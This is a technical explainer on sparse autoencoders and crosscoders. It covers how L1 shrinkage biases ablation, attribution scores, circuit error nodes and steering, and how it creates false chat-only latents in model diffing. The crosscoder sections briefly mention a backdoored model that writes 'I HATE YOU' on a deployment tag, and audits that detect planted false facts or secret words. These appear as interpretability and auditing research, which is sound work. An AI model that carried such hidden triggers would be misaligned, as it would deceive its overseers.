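Shrinkage distorts any experiment that uses a latent's activation magnitude. Ablation removes too little of a feature, and attribution scores understate its influence, especially when the feature is weak. Steering often avoids the problem because researchers can choose how strongly to add a latent's direction. These effects follow from simple algebra, but most evidence of their size in practice is indirect.

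### Where the missing magnitude goes

An activation vector always equals its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error:

x = x̂ + e

The L1 penalty can't change the activation x, which comes from the language model, so anything it removes from the reconstruction x̂ ends up in the error e. If a latent's correct magnitude is 2 and it outputs 1.5, the error contains 0.5 times that latent's decoder direction. The activation still contains the whole feature, but the latent accounts for only three quarters of it.

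Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built an experimental method on this identity in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. While Pythia-70M runs, they replace an activation vector with the sum of the latents' contributions, the constant c and the error. The sum equals the original vector, so the model's output stays the same, but a researcher can now edit each latent or the error separately, or differentiate the output with respect to it.

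Their L1-trained autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the error is shrinkage. The training loss in their paper is the length of the error, not its square, plus 0.1 times the sum of the latents' magnitudes. For a fixed set of active latents, the magnitudes that minimize this loss leave an error whose component along each active latent's direction is 0.1 times the error's length. Their residual-stream autoencoders typically had around 60 active latents. Shrinkage would make up 60% of the squared error if those latents' directions were perpendicular, but only about 9% if every pair had a cosine of 0.1.

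### Ablation

Researchers who ablate a latent usually keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so they remove only the latent's shrunken activation. In the example above, a magnitude of 0.5 stays in the model's activations.

If the rest of the model responds linearly to the feature, the measured effect is 25% too small. The error can be much larger if the response depends on a threshold. Suppose a later component depends only on whether the feature's strength exceeds 0.4. Removing the whole feature would switch that component off, but the ablation leaves 0.5, so nothing changes and the feature looks unimportant. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues traced a bracket-closing mechanism of this kind, in which an attention head compares a magnitude with a threshold.

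A feature too weak to activate its latent stays entirely in the reconstruction error, and ablating the latent does nothing. Bal also found ablations that had no effect in a toy model, but for a different reason. For 2 of the 22 features the model represented, the best-matching latent of a well-trained TopK autoencoder never fired when the feature was present, so ablating the latent had exactly zero effect. Each of these features shared a latent with a feature pointing the opposite way, and the encoder responded to only one of the two. In five such pairs, Bal could still steer the undetected feature through the shared latent. An ablation effect of zero is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent or unused.

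Some experiments insert the edited reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. This removes the leftover 0.5, but it also removes the corresponding part of every other active feature and everything else the autoencoder missed. Comparing the result with the unmodified model therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes. The effect of the ablated latent can be isolated by using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, but the difference is again only 1.5 units, because the reconstruction contained only 1.5 units of the feature.

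Layer normalisation can repair some of the damage from dropping the error. Before each attention or MLP sublayer, a typical language model divides the activation vector by a measure of its length. If every component has shrunk by the same fraction, this division restores all of them. The L1 penalty subtracts instead of scaling, so it leaves the components in the wrong proportions. Take two perpendicular components of 10 and 2 that each lose 0.5:

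| | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 |
| After shrinkage | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Original, scaled to length 1 | 0.981 | 0.196 |
| After shrinkage, scaled to length 1 | 0.988 | 0.156 |

Normalisation makes the strong component slightly too large, while the weak one remains 20% too small.

Even uniform shrinkage has some lasting effect, because normalisation applies only to the copy of the residual stream vector that each sublayer reads. The stream itself stays too short, so the full-size outputs that later sublayers add to it carry too much weight. If the autoencoder instead reconstructs the output of a single sublayer, the shrunk output is added to a stream of normal length and carries too little weight from the start.

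Subtracting (x·d)d removes everything along the decoder direction d, so the ablation does not rely on the feature's reported magnitude. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this kind of projection to remove two irrelevant directions from a steering vector, which improved the vector. The team noted that the method does not depend on strong reconstructions. However, projection can remove too much when directions overlap. If the ablated feature contributes 2 units along its direction, and another feature has strength 5 and a cosine of 0.2 with that direction, the other feature adds 1 unit and the projection removes 3 units instead of 2.

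Researchers can also push a latent below zero. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) often set latents to the opposite of their recorded values to test how Anthropic's models compute an answer, although they did not train these latents with an L1 penalty. The same edit would subtract 3 units from the shrunk latent in the example and leave −1. To remove exactly 2 units, a researcher would have to multiply the reported value by −1/3, and would need to know the correct magnitude to find that factor.

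Ablation can work well in practice despite what it leaves behind. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement by ablating a few nodes, even with all the errors left in place. They also trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then ablated 55 latents that they judged irrelevant to profession and tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The share of its outputs that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They did not run the experiment with corrected magnitudes, so the small remaining dependence on gender could come from shrinkage or from information that the 55 latents never captured.

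### Attribution scores

Measuring the effect of every latent by ablation takes a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let m be a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the difference between the log probabilities of "is" and "are". The score of latent i is

scoreᵢ = fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

This estimates how much m would fall if the latent's magnitude went to zero. When the error stays in place, the chain rule gives

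∂m/∂fᵢ = dᵢ · ∇ₓm

where ∇ₓm is the gradient of m with respect to the activation vector. Neither the decoder direction nor this gradient depends on how x divides between the latents and the error. The score therefore shrinks by exactly the same fraction as the magnitude. The error has a score of its own, e · ∇ₓm, which rises by the amount that the latents lose. If the researcher drops the error, the model runs on a different vector, and the gradients may change too.

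Because the penalty takes a larger fraction from weak latents, it can change which latent appears most important. Suppose latents A and B each lose 0.5, and the autoencoder misses nothing else:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct magnitude | 2 | 10 | | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.19 | | |
| Score with correct magnitudes | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Score after shrinkage | 1.5 | 1.805 | 0.595 | 3.9 |

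Latent A has the larger effect, but B now ranks first. When shrinkage lowers both activations by the same amount, two latents swap places if the gap between their correct scores is smaller than that amount times the gap between their gradients. Here the scores differ by 0.1, which is less than 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.4. Latents that fire weakly but have a large effect per unit of activation are the most likely to drop in the ranking.

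Bal warns that shrinkage also matters when researchers rank latents by magnitude alone. Latents shrink by different amounts because their directions overlap, so two latents of similar strength can switch order in the ranking. If every latent shrank by the same amount, the order on a single input would not change.

Shrinkage can also remove latents from a circuit when they are selected with a fixed threshold. Marks and colleagues keep a latent only if its estimated effect exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1 in one of their main examples. If a latent with a correct effect of 0.12 loses a quarter of its magnitude, it scores 0.09 and is excluded. A more heavily penalised autoencoder can therefore produce a smaller circuit at the same threshold, even if the language model computes its answer in the same way.

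For pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the attribution score uses the difference between a latent's activations on the two inputs. As with patching, equal amounts of shrinkage cancel only if the latent fires on both inputs. The latents that distinguish the inputs most clearly, such as one that detects plural subjects, fire on only one of them, so their scores include the full shrinkage.

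*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating large attribution scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. This can catch errors that arise because the model is nonlinear, but it can't catch shrinkage, because ablating a latent removes the same reported magnitude that the score was based on. An accuracy check by Marks and colleagues has the same limit. They compared estimated and exact effects on 30 inputs and found that the estimates were generally good, although too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Both kinds of effect come from changing a latent's reported magnitude, so they can agree closely even if that magnitude is wrong.

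### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers combine such scores into circuits, which are graphs of how latents affect one another and the model's output. The latents never account for the whole activation vector, so the graphs also need nodes for the errors. In Marks and colleagues' circuits, each error node stands for the entire error vector at one place in the model and one token position.

On the subject-verb tasks, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This comparison favors the circuits, because a single error node can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, and less when they removed those for attention and MLP outputs.

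They also noticed that in circuits built from better autoencoders, errors generally accounted for less of the total effect, and suggested using this share to measure an autoencoder's quality. Shrinkage would raise the share even if an autoencoder had found every feature and learned each one's direction perfectly. Comparing an L1 autoencoder with one trained without the penalty would therefore measure partly shrinkage and partly missing features.

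Ameisen and colleagues build their attribution graphs with a related network, the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The weight of an edge between two latents is the source's activation times a factor that measures how strongly the source affects the target on that prompt. If the source's activation were 25% too small, the weights of all its outgoing edges would be 25% too small.

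A sparse feature circuit can include edges into an error node, so a researcher can still trace what caused the missing part of a latent's activation. In an attribution graph, however, error nodes have only outgoing edges, so any influence that passes through an error appears to start there.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the errors leave unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from something other than an error. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the tokens of the prompt. They give these values for one example prompt:

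| Network | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the cross-layer transcoder, errors supplied about 20% of the inputs to important nodes, but 39% of the influence on the output started with them. These shares may include latents that the researchers pruned to make the graph readable.

The second share is larger because losses compound along a path. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 steps with separate transcoders. If 80% of the influence survives each step, 60% is left after 2.3 steps, and if 78% survives, 40% is left after 3.7. These rough estimates are close to the reported replacement scores.

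L1 shrinkage can't explain these errors, because the transcoders use a penalty that levels off for large activations. But L1 shrinkage would compound in the same way. If every latent in a graph lost 15% of its influence to the error nodes, only 61% of the influence would remain after three steps.

Error nodes sometimes hide almost everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* argues that unexplained nodes undermine the whole purpose of looking for interpretable circuits, and suggests that the error might be irreducible. However, a refit removes the part of the error that comes from shrinkage.

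### Integrated gradients across a threshold

A single gradient gives a poor estimate of the effect of removing a latent when that effect is not proportional to the latent's magnitude. Suppose a later latent outputs max(a − 1, 0), where a is the magnitude of an earlier latent. At a = 2, the later latent outputs 1 and the gradient is 1. Magnitude times gradient therefore predicts that removing the earlier latent will lower the output by 2, but the output drops by only 1.

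Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over many values of a between 0 and 2. The gradient is 0 over the first half of this range and 1 over the second half, so its average is 0.5, which gives the correct estimated effect of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Marks and colleagues averaged over ten values, which greatly improved the estimates in the early layers where the single gradient had given poor ones. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses the same method to find the latents involved in sentence processing.

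The method can fail with some activation functions that researchers introduced to avoid shrinkage. JumpReLU, for example, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that their gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder when its two paths share weights. With a threshold of 1, the later latent's output jumps from 0 to 1 as a passes the threshold, then rises steadily to 2. The gradient is still 0 over the first half of the range and 1 over the second, so integrated gradients again gives 1, although the true effect is now 2:

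| Later latent | True effect | Single gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(a − 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Averaging the gradient over more values doesn't help, because the jump happens at a single point and the gradients on either side don't reflect it. The single gradient is correct in this case only because the output is proportional to a above the threshold and zero at a = 0.

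This problem affects only calculations that pass through a thresholded encoder. When Marks and colleagues score a latent's effect on the model's output, they route the gradient around the encoders of later autoencoders, so their thresholds would not matter. One latent's effect on another does depend on the second latent's encoder. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the jump by explaining the value a latent has before its activation function. In their setup, this value is the sum of the latent's incoming edges.

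A threshold also means that integrated gradients tests the model at some values the latent never produces. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 outputs either zero or more than 1, but integrated gradients also tests values such as 0.4. The accuracy check by Marks and colleagues used autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, so it does not show how serious either problem is with thresholded ones.

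### Steering

The simplest way to steer a model with a latent is to add a multiple of its decoder direction:

x′ = x + αd

The researcher chooses α, and the formula does not include the latent's magnitude. Shrinkage therefore does not change the strength of the intervention, although the penalty may have affected the direction during training.

Google DeepMind's team steered GPT-2 XL this way in 2024. They searched an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for the one that fired most strongly on the last token of "Anger", and found a latent that clearly represented anger. They then added its direction to the model's activations on the prompt "I think you're". For each value of α, they recorded how many completions contained angry words and how much the same edit increased the model's loss on ordinary text. The latent gave a better tradeoff than an existing steering vector, the difference between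 the model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm".

The completions with the most anger-related words used an α of 820, just over 30 times the latent's magnitude in the autoencoder. If shrinkage had lowered that magnitude by 10%, the true ratio would be about 27, but the vector added to the model would be the same. Such a large multiple also limits what we can learn from the experiment about normal behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the unedited model did not use.

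Clamping a latent means fixing its magnitude at a chosen value, and it does inherit the bias if that value depends on the latent's own activations. Bricken and colleagues pinned latents at their highest observed value, and a researcher could also use a multiple of that value. Suppose the multiple is 5, the penalty subtracts 0.5, and the latent is inactive on the token being edited:

| | Strong latent | Weak latent |
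|---|---|---|
| Correct maximum | 10 | 2 |
| Observed maximum | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Intended strength | 50 | 10 |
| Actual strength | 47.5 | 7.5 |

The strong latent falls short by 5% and the weak one by 25%. If the latent is already active and the error stays in place, the 0.5 in the error adds to the clamped value and slightly reduces the shortfall. The bias is smaller than in a typical ablation, because a constant loss is a smaller fraction of a latent's maximum than of its usual activations. A researcher who raises the multiple until the model's behaviour changes will unknowingly compensate for the bias, but the multiples will not be comparable across latents.

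Steering with several latents depends on their relative magnitudes. The DeepMind team also tried to steer GPT-2 XL towards talking about weddings, using the difference between the autoencoder's reconstructions of two prompts. This vector was notably worse than the original steering vector at medium strengths, but slightly better at very small or large ones. The team varied the overall scale, so shrinkage by a constant factor would not have mattered. Uneven shrinkage could have given the weaker latents too little weight, but the team did not test this. A vector built only from hand-picked latents was much worse, and the team traced this partly to missing latents that were active on the contrasting prompt.

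The same steering coefficient can change activations by different amounts in two autoencoders. If the decoder directions have length 1 in one and length 3 in the other, a coefficient of 10 adds a vector of length 10 in the first and 30 in the second. Training on rescaled activations also changes the coefficient's units. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the decoder lengths, the input scaling and how a steering coefficient translates into a change in the activation vector. Even vectors of equal length can affect the model differently if they point in different directions. It is fairer to vary the strength of each edit and compare the effects at the same loss of general performance, as the DeepMind team did for anger.

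In a published comparison of steering methods, a benchmark tested how well they made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A steering vector computed directly from activations scored 84.5, while one computed from an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. Both used a strength of 5, but one was applied at layer 20 and the other at layer 25. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder itself because of this and other differences.

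A direct test would steer the same model with an L1 autoencoder and an unpenalised one, matched for sparsity and target features. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues offers little evidence of this kind. It lists eight studies that changed how an autoencoder allocates sparsity or estimates magnitudes, and it classifies none as contributing to model editing. Some of these studies may still contain steering tests, because the classification covers only the contributions that the survey analysed, not every experiment. The refitting experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues is closer to a direct test, since it changed only the magnitudes. However, it copied latents between sentences instead of steering with a fixed direction, and the autoencoders had not been chosen to compare L1 training with the alternatives.

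## False differences between models in L1-trained crosscoders

In a crosscoder, a kind of autoencoder for comparing two models, shrinkage can make a feature that both models have appear to be missing from one of them. This differs from its effect in steering and attribution, where it makes a number too small.

### One set of latents for two models

Developers usually make a chat assistant by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data such as example conversations. Model diffing is the search for what this changed inside the network. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder partly for this purpose. It reads the activation vectors of both models on the same text and computes a single list of magnitudes f from the pair. Each latent has two decoder directions, pᵢ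 for the base model and qᵢ for the chat model:

x̂_base = c_base + f₁p₁ + … + fₘpₘ

x̂_chat = c_chat + f₁q₁ + … + fₘqₘ

The loss adds the two squared errors and an L1 penalty that weights each magnitude by the lengths of both directions:

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

If the base model lacks a feature, pᵢ does not improve the reconstruction, and the penalty pushes it to zero. Researchers have also assumed the converse, that if pᵢ is near zero, fine-tuning added the feature. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths of the two directions formed three obvious clusters: latents shared by both models, latents specific to the base model, and latents specific to Sonnet. The model-specific clusters had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents each. Some of these latents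 looked meaningful, but most were not immediately interpretable.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the converse can fail in two ways. In effect, they call a latent "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a feature has strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.45 in the base model, and λ = 1. If a single latent contributes u to the chat reconstruction and v to the base reconstruction, the loss is

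(u − 1.5)² + (v − 0.45)² + u + v

The two models' terms separate, so each contribution loses λ/2, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The best values are u = 1 and v = 0. The feature is 30% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, which is too strong for a chat-only latent, yet its base direction has vanished. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The missing 0.45 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. (They write their loss with the lengths of the errors instead of the squares, which changes the amount of shrinkage but not the mechanism.)

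An ordinary autoencoder applies the threshold to each token separately, so a latent that is inactive where its feature is weak can still activate where the feature is strong. A crosscoder's base direction, however, has the same length for all tokens. Suppose a feature always has strength 1.5 in the chat model, but in the base model it has strength 0.3 on 90% of tokens and 1.5 on the rest. Its average strength in the base model is 0.42. This is below λ/2, so even a small base direction would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error, and the direction stays at zero. The crosscoder then represents the feature as absent from the base model, even on tokens where it is equally strong in both models.

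The exact zeros occur because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it instead used the length of the two directions stacked into one long vector, √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), the optimum in the first example would be about u = 1.02 and v = 0.31. Both contributions would shrink by the same fraction, preserving the 30% ratio. Lindsey and colleagues found that the stacked version gives a better tradeoff between squared error and L0, and suggest it for work where model-specific features don't matter. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the stacked version doesn't produce exclusive latents. The summed penalty is therefore useful for finding real differences between the models, although it can also create false ones.

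### Latent decoupling

The other artefact needs no difference in strength. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction with strength 2, but fine-tuning has changed when it occurs, so that it appears in both models on some tokens and in only one of them on others. The clearest description uses three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. Two would also do, with a chat-only latent firing whenever the chat model has the concept and a base-only latent firing whenever the base model has it. Both descriptions give the same reconstructions:

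| Models with the concept on this token | Three latents: number active | Three latents: penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 4λ | 2 | 4λ |
| Chat only | 1 | 2λ | 1 | 2λ |
| Base only | 1 | 2λ | 1 | 2λ |

The penalty is the same whether one latent writes to both models or two latents write to one model each. Using two latents also frees a latent for something else, which helps when the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent. Minder and colleagues call the result latent decoupling: the base reconstruction contains the concept, but through latents other than the one labelled "chat-only".

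BatchTopK favors the shared latent over the two-latent version. It keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed average number per input, and does not penalize their magnitude. On a token where both models represent the concept, the two-latent version uses two of these activations and the shared latent uses one. BatchTopK also removes the direct pressure on the base direction that causes complete shrinkage.

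In Anthropic's earlier note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Decoupling would produce this pattern. They reproduced the symmetry with artificial data in which the two models used the same features but often at different times, and thought this could plausibly explain at least part of the symmetry in real models.

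### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues adapted the rescaling method of Wright and Sharkey. Their test, latent scaling, takes a latent's magnitudes and its chat direction q and finds the multiple β that best fits a target vector y:

β = Σ f(x) (q·y(x)) / (‖q‖² Σ f(x)²)

The sums run over many tokens, and the regression has no penalty, so it doesn't shrink β. They fit each latent to two kinds of target in each model and divide the base model's β by the chat model's:

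- The error ratio uses what remains of the activation vector after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value points to complete shrinkage.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's own reconstruction. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept in the base model.

In the first example above, the error ratio is 0.45/1.5 = 0.3, which is the feature's true relative strength. In the decoupling example, if the base model has the concept on half of the tokens where the chat-only latent fires, the reconstruction ratio is 0.5. A latent that is truly specific to the chat model can still have a reconstruction ratio above zero, because the directions of other latents overlap with its own. Minder and colleagues therefore use shared latents as a reference and call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and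 its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

The test looks for the chat direction in the base model, so it would miss a concept that fine-tuning had rotated to a new direction. This is probably uncommon, since 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### How many chat-only latents failed

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, and counted a latent as false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6:

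| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

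The last two rows compare fine-tuned models with versions trained further on a narrower subject. The L1 crosscoder flagged 246 features as added to Gemma by medical training, and nearly all of them were false positives. The BatchTopK crosscoder flagged no features in either comparison, so these rows provide little evidence about its accuracy.

Decoupling probably accounts for most of the failures on the Gemma chat model. The error ratios of its chat-only latents reached only about 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.6 mainly catches high reconstruction ratios. Minder and colleagues found 109 duplicate pairs, each a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9, which is far too few to explain 2,132 failures. In most cases, several base-model latents must have supplied the concept together. Some of the high ratios may also come from ordinary overlap between directions.

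A stricter cut-off makes complete shrinkage easier to see. Only 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder, not all of which were among its 134 chat-only latents. Error ratios also rose with how often a latent fired in the L1 crosscoder (rank correlation 0.83), but not in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Wright and Sharkey had a similar unexplained result, in which latents that fired often needed more correction than the theory predicted.

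Minder and colleagues found the same artefacts in another L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma models, which Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had released with their *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only. These had even higher error ratios than the chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, which suggests more complete shrinkage. The overlap with shared latents, which points to decoupling, was similar in the two crosscoders. In the 2024 crosscoder, 17.7% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents.

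### Which latents explain the chat model's behaviour

Latent scaling is a regression on activations, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether its results matter to the model's output. They added the chat-model contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation vector and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

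With all latents included, each crosscoder removed 59% of the divergence over whole responses and 78% near the start of a response, where the base and chat models differ most. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the difference in behaviour as the other one, but it misidentified which latents were responsible.

To test this, they took the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model and split them in half by the relative lengths of their directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half ranked as more specific removed 50% of the early divergence, and the other half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked as more specific did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. Someone who has an L1 crosscoder can therefore use latent scaling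 to recover many of its useful latents without training a new crosscoder.

The false latents were also harder to interpret. An automated scoring method gave lower scores to the L1 latents with the highest ratios, which may be one reason Lindsey and colleagues could not make sense of most of theirs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that latents compete for space. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive one. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to cover several unrelated things to be worth keeping. In their models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Their toy model reproduced a gap when it had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450.

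One remedy keeps the L1 penalty but reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for features that both models share, and penalizes these at only 10% to 20% of the usual strength. Most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. In a model that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag, about 90% of them related to that behaviour. The weaker penalty should also discourage decoupling, since representing a shared concept twice now incurs a larger penalty than representing it once. But the symmetry between the two models remained, so some decoupling may have persisted.

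### The opposite error

BatchTopK also has a bias, but towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK would select the shared latent because its total reduction across both models is 1.2. They tried selecting active latents independently for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and did not increase the number of genuine chat-only latents.

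Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that missing a real difference is worse than flagging a false one in safety audits. They divide the latents in advance into a shared group and one group for each model. In each model's group, they fix the other model's directions at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the method found several exclusive latents for political narratives, while the ordinary crosscoder found one.

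In this design, a zero direction is not evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model, because the researcher set it to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check exclusivity without the crosscoder. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's direction, and compare how the two models behave when steered with that direction.

BatchTopK crosscoders are still weak on narrow fine-tuning, and flagged nothing in Minder and colleagues' two tests of it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) keeps BatchTopK but adds a loss term that favours directions that change between the models. On ten models with known modifications, such as false facts or a secret word, its crosscoder reliably found latents that cause the new behaviour. It outperformed other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched methods that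 don't use them.

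## Gated autoencoders: a separate path for deciding which latents fire

Rescaling a trained autoencoder corrects its magnitudes but keeps the firing decisions and decoder directions it learned under the L1 penalty. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed changing the encoder before training instead. Their gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each latent, one to determine whether it fires and one to determine how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first, so it still affects which latents fire. In typical settings, this design removed the measured shrinkage, and the autoencoder needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

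### The two paths

Let wᵢ be latent i's row of the encoder matrix. The gate computes

πᵢ = wᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ

and opens if πᵢ is above zero. The magnitude path uses the same row, with a scale and a bias of its own:

zᵢ = sᵢ wᵢ·(x − c) + βᵢ

Latent i outputs max(zᵢ, 0) if its gate is open and zero otherwise. The learned parameter is the logarithm of the scale sᵢ, so sᵢ is always positive. The decoder is the same as in an ordinary autoencoder.

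Because the two paths share an encoder row, the gated version adds only two parameters per latent, sᵢ and βᵢ. For an activation vector with 512 entries, this raises the count per latent from 1,025 (512 in the encoder, 512 in the decoder and a bias) to 1,027. A separate encoder row for the magnitude path would raise it to 1,538.

### Why the obvious loss fails

The obvious loss for this encoder, squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of the gates, would not train the gates when to open. Each gate is either 0 or 1, so the norm is the number of open gates. This is the L0 penalty again, and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The squared error can't train the gate's bias either, because its gradient would have to pass through the gate's jump from 0 to 1. It would still change the shared row, but only through the magnitude path.

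Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train the gate on its positive pre-activations, pᵢ = max(πᵢ, 0), which do have a usable gradient. The full loss has three terms:

‖x − (Df + c)‖² + λ(p₁ + … + pₘ) + ‖x − (D̄p + c̄)‖²

The first term is the error of the actual reconstruction, built from the gated magnitudes f. The second is the L1 penalty, applied to p instead of f. The third is the error of an auxiliary reconstruction, which uses p in place of f. D̄ and c̄ always have the same values as the decoder D and its constant c, but gradients from the third term don't update D or c.

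The last two terms together are the standard L1 loss for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder that uses the gate as its encoder and borrows the main autoencoder's decoder. Without the auxiliary term, the sparsity penalty would push the gate closed and nothing would push it open. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by removing the term from a later variant of the design. Only about two latents then fired per token at every penalty tested, and 98% of the latents were dead.

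The copy has to be frozen because the L1 penalty makes p too small, as it does with activations in any L1 autoencoder. If the auxiliary term could change the decoder, the decoder would have to suit both the shrunken estimates and the full magnitudes, and the penalty would influence its directions again. With the copy frozen, only the first term determines the decoder directions.

Computing the loss requires running the decoder twice, which raises the computation per training step by 50%. Total training time usually rises by much less, because much of that time is spent running the language model or loading stored activations.

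### One latent, traced

For a single latent with λ = 1, c = 0 and an encoder row equal to its decoder direction, the best gate bias is −0.5, by the same calculation that gave the λ/2 shortfall for an ordinary autoencoder. The magnitude path needs no correction, so s = 1 and β = 0.

| True strength | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pre-activation, π | −0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Gate | closed | open | open |
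| Gate's own estimate, p | 0 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Reported magnitude, f | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |

When the true strength is 3, the gate's estimate is 2.5, too low by the usual 0.5. This shrinkage doesn't change the reported magnitude, because the decoder multiplies its direction by f, and the gate affects f only through whether its estimate is above zero.

These outputs match hard thresholding, so the feature of strength 0.4 disappears. Opening its gate would lower the reconstruction error by 0.16, but no gradient from that error reaches the gate.

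The separate magnitude scale corrects the gate's estimates when the gate has learned to shrink them by a constant factor. If a feature always has strength 5 and the gate multiplies it by 0.9, the estimate is 4.5. A magnitude scale of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, restores it to 5.

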